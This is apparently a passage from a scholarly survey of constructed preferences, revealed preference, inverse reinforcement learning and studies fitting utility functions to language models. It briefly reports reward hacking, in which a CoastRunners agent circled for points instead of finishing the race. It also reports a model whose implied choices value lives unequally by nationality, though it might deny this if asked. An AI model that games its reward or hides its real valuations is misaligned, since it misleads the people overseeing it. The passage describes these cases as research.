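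Preference reversals are strong evidence against direct knowledge, since a person who knew how much she valued two bets should not rank them differently a few minutes later. They are weaker evidence against biased reporting, because two ways of asking can give different answers about the same underlying value, just as two thermometers can give different readings of the same temperature. Lichtenstein and Slovic first interpreted their Las Vegas results as biased reporting, writing that people's strategies may "do an injustice to" their "underlying system of values".

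On this reading, it is hard to tell which answers are biased. Scale compatibility explains how the prices go wrong, which is a reason to trust the choices instead. But in the road-safety problem the choices look just as suspect, since people may be picking the option that is easier to justify. When two thermometers disagree, we can check both against a better instrument, but we have no independent measure of preferences against which to check choices and prices.

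### Discovered through experience

Plott later proposed that people discover their preferences. On this view, a person in an unfamiliar situation does not yet know what she wants, but finds out through practice and feedback. The markets that eliminated preference reversals seem to support him.

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, studied how preferences become stable. They tested 84 students on unpleasant noises, because people had no previous preferences about them. The noises varied in loudness, length and the payment offered for listening. Some students only read descriptions of the noises, some also heard them, and others chose between them. Afterwards, all the students compared every possible pair of ten new noises. Preferences stabilized fastest among students whose earlier choices had involved real trade-offs. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that people construct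 preferences when they are new to something and develop stable ones with experience.

Preferences can become stable without having existed beforehand. A trader who loses money whenever her choices and prices conflict has a reason to bring them into line. She can lower her price for the long shot or choose it, and the penalty gives her no reason to do one instead of the other. Savage could also have resolved the conflict either way when he corrected his answers to Allais. A better test would be to give similar people different early experiences. If they were discovering preferences they already had, those experiences should not change where their answers settle. If they were constructing their preferences, the early experiences could have a lasting effect.

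### Mistakes caused by complexity

People may also have clear preferences but find it hard to work out what those preferences imply. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, looked for mistakes of this kind in a setting with a right answer. He described a lottery as 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery, participants received the contents of one box opened at random. In what he called its "mirror", they received the average of all the boxes, $22.50 for certain. Anyone who prefers more money to less should value this mirror at exactly $22.50.

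In the main experiment, 184 people valued both lotteries and mirrors. They valued likely gains below their average payoff and unlikely gains above it, and did the reverse for losses. Economists usually attribute this pattern to attitudes to risk, but it was about 97 percent as strong for the mirrors, which involved no risk. People who made larger errors with the mirrors also valued the lotteries further from their average payoff.

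Oprea also elicited values in two ways, with a list of choices and with a selling-price method like the one in Las Vegas. Switching methods changed people's valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did, and it had nearly the same effect on mirrors as on lotteries. Everyone in the mirror task presumably wanted more money, yet their answers still depended on how he asked. For the constructive view, this means that a failure of procedure invariance is not enough to show that a person had no relevant preference beforehand.

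Researchers disagree about how much of the pattern is explained by complexity. In *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity Comment*, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that 75 percent of participants had made errors on the comprehension questions. Some may have mistaken the mirrors for lotteries. The other 25 percent mostly valued mirrors correctly but still showed the familiar pattern with lotteries.

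Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that this result depends on using the median. When he uses the mean, even participants who made no errors on the questions undervalue and overvalue mirrors in the familiar way, and these misvaluations still predict how they value lotteries. He adds that the questions were meant to train participants, who made fewer errors as they went along.

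Both findings can be true. If the median error is zero but the mean is not, many careful participants valued the mirrors correctly while others erred mostly in one direction. Complexity then explains some of the pattern, and the rest could reflect real attitudes to risk or the extra difficulty of valuing an option whose outcome is uncertain. The experiment also leaves open harder cases, such as weighing lives against money, where no calculation gives the right answer.

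### What is left for utility to represent

If choosing and pricing produce different orderings, a formalist has no single set of preferences to represent. He could count only choices, as revealed preference theorists do, but then he would have to ignore matching questions, including the one that gave the traveller her figure of 0.7. Choices also change with how the options are described.

A realist can still believe that desires have a definite strength which people report badly, but he needs a way to find it. His advice to the Allais chooser depended on exactly how strongly she desired $1 million, and rewording the question could easily change her answer. If she forms the desire only when he asks, she had no existing utility to report. Functionalists also have trouble, because they look for the coherent preferences closest to a person's own. If her choices support one ordering and the prices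 she puts on the options support another, both orderings may be equally close.

People do have many firm preferences before they are asked for them, which limits how far the constructive view applies. Tversky and his colleagues assumed that their participants preferred $12 to $8, but the two Las Vegas bets were hard to rank because they had the same average value. Slovic applies the constructive view to important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar choices, such as those about jobs, homes and surgery. People facing such a choice may already know that they want more money and less pain, but may not have decided how much money they would give up to reduce pain.

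### Architects and archaeologists

Economists face this problem when they use surveys to ask what people would pay for cleaner air or a protected wetland. In one experiment Slovic describes, 41 percent of people chose better air quality over a computer upgrade but put a higher cash value on the upgrade. Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed in 1993 that survey designers should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects", and help people build a value they can defend.

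They suggest using multi-attribute utility theory. A person identifies the things that matter to her in a decision, judges how well each option does on them, and decides how much weight to give each one. A formula then combines her answers into an overall utility for each option. Here the utility function comes before her preference between the options and helps her form it, whereas the dilemma about guidance assumed that she already had that preference.

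This makes the architect's choice of method important. In the road-safety problem, an official will find support for the programme that saves more lives if he asks people to choose, and for the cheaper one if he asks them to match. Consistency alone will not settle which answer is better, because a person could build a consistent set of values around either. A reasonable first step is to show her both answers and let her work out why they differ. She might decide that she chose the life-saving programme without considering other uses for the money, or filled in the missing figure without considering the deaths.

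There is more reason to base the decision on her final answer if she understands the trade-off, still accepts the answer after seeing the alternatives, and gives the same answer when asked in another way. These tests can rule out careless or manipulated answers, but two people could pass them all and still disagree, and the same person might have passed them with a different answer if she had started from a different question. Slovic accepts this, and thinks that quite different justifications can be equally legitimate if people have thought them through.

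The philosopher Douglas MacLean applied this idea to medicine. Doctors are supposed to give patients the facts and let them decide. But if patients form their preferences while talking with the doctor, she is helping to shape the preferences she is supposed to respect. MacLean thought she should do this consciously and without dominating the patient, which takes a longer and more interactive conversation than usual.

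## What do choices reveal about values?

If people's answers depend on how someone asks, an economist might prefer to ignore what they say and look only at what they choose. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended this policy in a 2008 paper, "The case for mindless economics". Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find three claims in it:

- Economists should test their theories only against evidence about choices.
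- Two theories that predict the same choices are the same theory.
- An economic theory should represent people's choices, ideally as the maximization of some function.

On this view, a utility function redescribes a person's choices. It may help predict the next one, but it cannot explain any of them.

### Does utility explain choice?

Leaving psychology out lets decision theory apply more widely. People choose from habit, on impulse, out of duty or after long thought, and researchers have also applied the theory to rats and pigeons. As long as the choices are consistent, a utility function can summarize them, whatever produced them.

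Dietrich and List think economists give up too much by equating preferences with choices. Physicists believe in electrons, which they cannot observe directly, because theories with electrons explain what they can observe. Archaeologists use old pots and pans as evidence for theories about how people lived. Economists can likewise treat choices as evidence of preferences, and what people say and how their brains respond may be evidence too. Dietrich and List still agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economists should not replace preferences with brain processes.

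The comparison with electrons shows that preferences could be real states that nobody observes directly, but not that decision theory's preferences are such states. Thoma argues that often they are not. Suppose someone drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, although she has both at home each day. Her flatmate explains that she prefers the taste of coffee but wanted steady nerves for a meeting on the second day. A decision theorist cannot describe the outcomes just as "coffee" and "tea", because she would then prefer each to the other. The theorist has to include the caffeine, the meeting, how much coffee is left and whether she is late. Decision theory's preferences are therefore about whole packages of features, while ordinary desires are about single features, such as the taste of coffee.

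A preference between whole packages explains very little. If a child swaps one picture card for another "because I preferred it", we still don't know whether she liked the picture or needed the card to complete a set. Often people haven't formed such a preference at all. Someone half asleep may make coffee thinking only of coffee, although she would have made tea before a meeting. Her choices are consistent, but she has never compared the two packages. Thoma argues that learning or evolution could produce this consistency as well as weighing options in the mind could, since inconsistent choosers lose out.

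Thoma concludes that even people who want to explain choices by desires, as Okasha does, should treat the theory's preferences as summaries of choice and then look for the desires behind the pattern, so her view does not lead to mindless economics. It is less convincing when people choose against their preferences. Thoma points out that a preference people failed to act on cannot explain what they did, but an economist may still need it to predict what they will do next or to judge whether they chose well.

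### From choices to beliefs and desires

Anyone who looks for the desires behind a pattern of choices has to make assumptions. Thoma identifies three in her chapter on decision theory:

1. The person's choices reflect her preferences.
2. Her preferences mostly satisfy the axioms.
3. The probabilities and utilities derived from her preferences match her real beliefs and desires.

Preference reversals and mistakes caused by complexity cast doubt on the first two claims. But the third could be false even of someone who never makes a mistake, because her preferences, like those of Zynda's agent, may fit different beliefs and a different decision rule equally well.

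In the boat decision, for example, the chances are even, and the utilities are 200 for a sound boat, 20 for a damaged one and 100 for home. If we replace every probability p with 9p + 1, certainty becomes 10, impossibility 1 and an even chance 5.5. These numbers break the laws of probability, because the two possibilities add up to 11, while the certainty that one of them is true is only 10.

Next, change the decision rule to undo the rescaling. Subtract 1 from each belief, multiply by the utility and add up the results:

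- Boat: 4.5 × 200 + 4.5 × 20 = 990
- Home: 4.5 × 100 + 4.5 × 100 = 900

These totals are nine times the expected utilities of 110 and 100. The same holds for every option, so an agent with the new beliefs and the new rule has exactly the same preferences as an expected utility maximizer. Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg likewise object that a representation theorem cannot establish what mental states a person actually has.

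One could answer that 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 10 is just another way of writing 0.5, much as the same temperature can be written in Fahrenheit or Celsius. That answer is enough for a formalist. But a realist who thinks that people's degrees of belief really obey the laws of probability is making a claim about their minds, and needs evidence for it other than their preferences. The realist might also argue that the usual account is simpler. AI researchers have examined how far an appeal to simplicity can go.

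### Machines that learn values from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a machine learns to collect as much reward as it can. Programmers can easily write the wrong one. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent got a high score by crashing round in circles and never finished the course. In inverse reinforcement learning, on which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published an early paper in 2000, the machine instead watches people and infers which reward function would explain what they do.

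People make mistakes, so researchers usually assume that a person chooses better options more often than worse ones, but not always. In the most common model, the probability of a choice c is proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of c), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If tea has a utility of 1 and coffee 0, someone with a β of 1 picks tea 73 percent of the time, and someone with a β of 5 picks it 99 percent of the time.

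The first person's choices would look exactly the same if her utilities were 0 for tea and 1 for coffee and her β were −1, so that she tended to pick what she liked less. Researchers rule this out by assuming that β is positive. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that some such assumption is unavoidable. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function and a "planner", which is whatever turns the rewards into actions. Suppose that someone always chooses tea:

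| Reading | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower reward |
| No values | 0 | 0 | Takes tea regardless |

A helpful machine would bring her tea if she is rational and coffee if she is anti-rational. If she has no values, it makes no difference what the machine brings. Watching her for longer would not help, since the proof already assumes full knowledge of what she would do in every situation. Any reward function fits her behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. So whatever the machine does, there is a reward function that fits her behaviour under which the machine falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

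When theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the planner. All three readings in the table are about as short as possible, because each consists of the behaviour and a brief instruction. A realistic account of a person is longer because it has to include her biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. Even if a machine found the realistic account, reversing both the rewards and the planner would give an opposite account of almost the same length.

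Program length depends on the programming language, so this part of the argument holds only for languages that can express such reversals briefly, as ordinary languages can. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that machines need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

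Since then, researchers have looked for suitable assumptions. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues suggested that machines could learn people's biases along with their preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that this requires some limit on the kinds of mistakes people can make. They propose "resource rationality", the idea that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. Acting from habit, for instance, saves the time and effort of planning. Resource rationality counts against the anti-rational reading, because someone who thinks hard to get what she least wants is not using her effort well.

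Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered this idea. They thought it would be extremely difficult to carry out, and objected that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. Even if the idea works, it supports their main point, because it relies on an assumption about people that behaviour alone does not establish.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also question whether machines should learn preferences. They argue, drawing on the psychology of constructed preferences, that people form preferences from reasons and from values such as honesty, health or beauty. A record of what someone chose leaves those reasons out, so it is a poor guide to what she would endorse in a new situation. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each of her values, weighs the values against one another where she can, and then decides. Sometimes she cannot weigh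 them, for example when choosing between a free country where she would risk poverty and a secure one without political freedom. Her preferences are then incomplete, and no single utility function can represent them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone affected should negotiate and agree on these standards. A defender of the preference-based approach could reply that negotiators also have to say what they want, and that their answers may depend on how they are asked. Negotiation at least requires people to give reasons, which a list of choices does not. A utility function can also include many of a person's values as separate features. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that this helps somewhat, but using such a function still requires assuming that the person can always trade one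 value against another.

### Utilities fitted to language models

Researchers also use choices to study the values of AI systems. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two they preferred. The models had to answer with a single letter, and the researchers swapped the order of the options to cancel any bias towards the first or second.

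They assumed that the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The model chooses x half the time if the two averages are equal, and 84 percent of the time if the difference between them equals the square root in the formula.

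Mazeika and colleagues found that a utility function fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, preferences were cyclic in fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes. The utilities of lotteries also came closer to the expected utilities of their prizes as models got larger. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method guarantees this match, but Mazeika and colleagues estimated utilities from how often a model chose each option, which does not guarantee it.

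Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this if asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in the models and increasingly guide their decisions. As evidence, they report that the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time when answering open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire.

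A formalist could accept all these numbers. They show that a utility function represents the models' answers well and predicts similar answers, but this would also be true if the models had no utilities until the researchers fitted them. Forced choices also make the answers look more complete than they otherwise might, because a model that can only reply "A" or "B" cannot say that it has no preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) criticize studies of models' values for relying so heavily on this format.

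### Do the fitted utilities affect behaviour?

If a model's utilities guide it, they should affect what it does in other settings. Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested this on five models in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026). They first measured each model's preferences among organizations and other entities in two ways, by having it make paired choices and by asking it for a full ranking. The results of the two methods correlated at 0.91 to 0.92, so the models passed a test of procedure invariance that people often fail.

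The preferences also predicted which entities the models would advise a user to donate to, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. But "which should I give to?" is close to the original question, "which do you prefer?", so similar answers are likely. When correct answers to a reading test would earn money for an entity, two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear pattern. On longer tasks that required the models to act on their own, preferences made no detectable difference.

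Preferences can also fail to carry over to other choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to direct questions with their moves in strategic games. When models had no persona to play, their answers suggested more concern for other players and the environment than their moves did.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They fitted utilities that predicted 94.4 percent of new choices by seven models. They then gave each model writing and translation tasks in a competition and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The model ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing about the outcomes.

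| Version tested | Compared with | Share of wins for the version tested |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked highly | Outcome it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Urged to do well | No urging | 76.8% |
| Told it was "world-class" | Told it was "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The models could do better or worse work, and the judges could tell the difference, but the prospect of a preferred outcome had no detectable effect on quality. A commenter on *do llms have desires*, a post about such tests on the forum LessWrong, pointed to a study in which models' reports of their motivation matched their choices. This match is more evidence that models rank outcomes consistently, but it does not show that the rankings affect effort. The lack of a detectable effect on quality does not rule out guidance altogether. A person can prefer one charity to another without writing a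 better essay for it, and a model's utilities might determine which option it picks without affecting how well it works.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found evidence of this more limited kind of guidance. They fitted utilities to two models' choices between tasks, and trained a simple formula to predict a task's utility from the model's internal activity while it read that task alone. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 and 0.94. In one of the models, Gemma-3-27B, they then pushed the activity along the direction the formula had picked out, up for one task and down for the other. As they went from pushing down for a task to pushing up for it, the chance that the model chose it rose from about 1 to about 99 percent. Pushing in a random direction had no effect.

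This is much stronger evidence than a good fit, because the researchers changed something inside the model and its choices changed as a result. The value was also present before the model compared the task with any other, which the dilemma about guidance seemed to rule out. Such a value is close to what a functionalist means by a real utility, but it was not tied to one fixed set of values. When the researchers told Gemma to play an evil character, harmful tasks scored higher than harmless ones, and the same direction still controlled its choices.

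Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked four models to diagnose patients or defer the decision, and inferred from the decisions how heavily each model weighed each kind of error. The inference depends on the models' beliefs, so they asked separately for the probability of disease. Leaving deferral aside, a model that diagnoses a disease to which it assigns a 20 percent probability must treat a missed case as at least four times as bad as a false alarm. If it assigns 60 percent, the same diagnosis implies only that it treats a missed case as at least two thirds as bad. The method assumes that models have something like beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, provide some support for this, finding that a single inferred degree of belief helps to predict highly capable models' responses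 to new prompts.

The costs that Yamin and colleagues inferred matched 61 to 82 percent of each model's decisions, while the costs the models reported in general terms matched only 24 to 58 percent. The inferred costs had an advantage because the researchers had fitted them to those same decisions. When prompted to use specific costs, the models usually changed their decisions in the right direction, but often by too much or too little, and sometimes in the wrong direction. When the researchers gave the models the correct probability of disease, which should have changed only their beliefs, the models deferred less often, as if deferring had become more costly.
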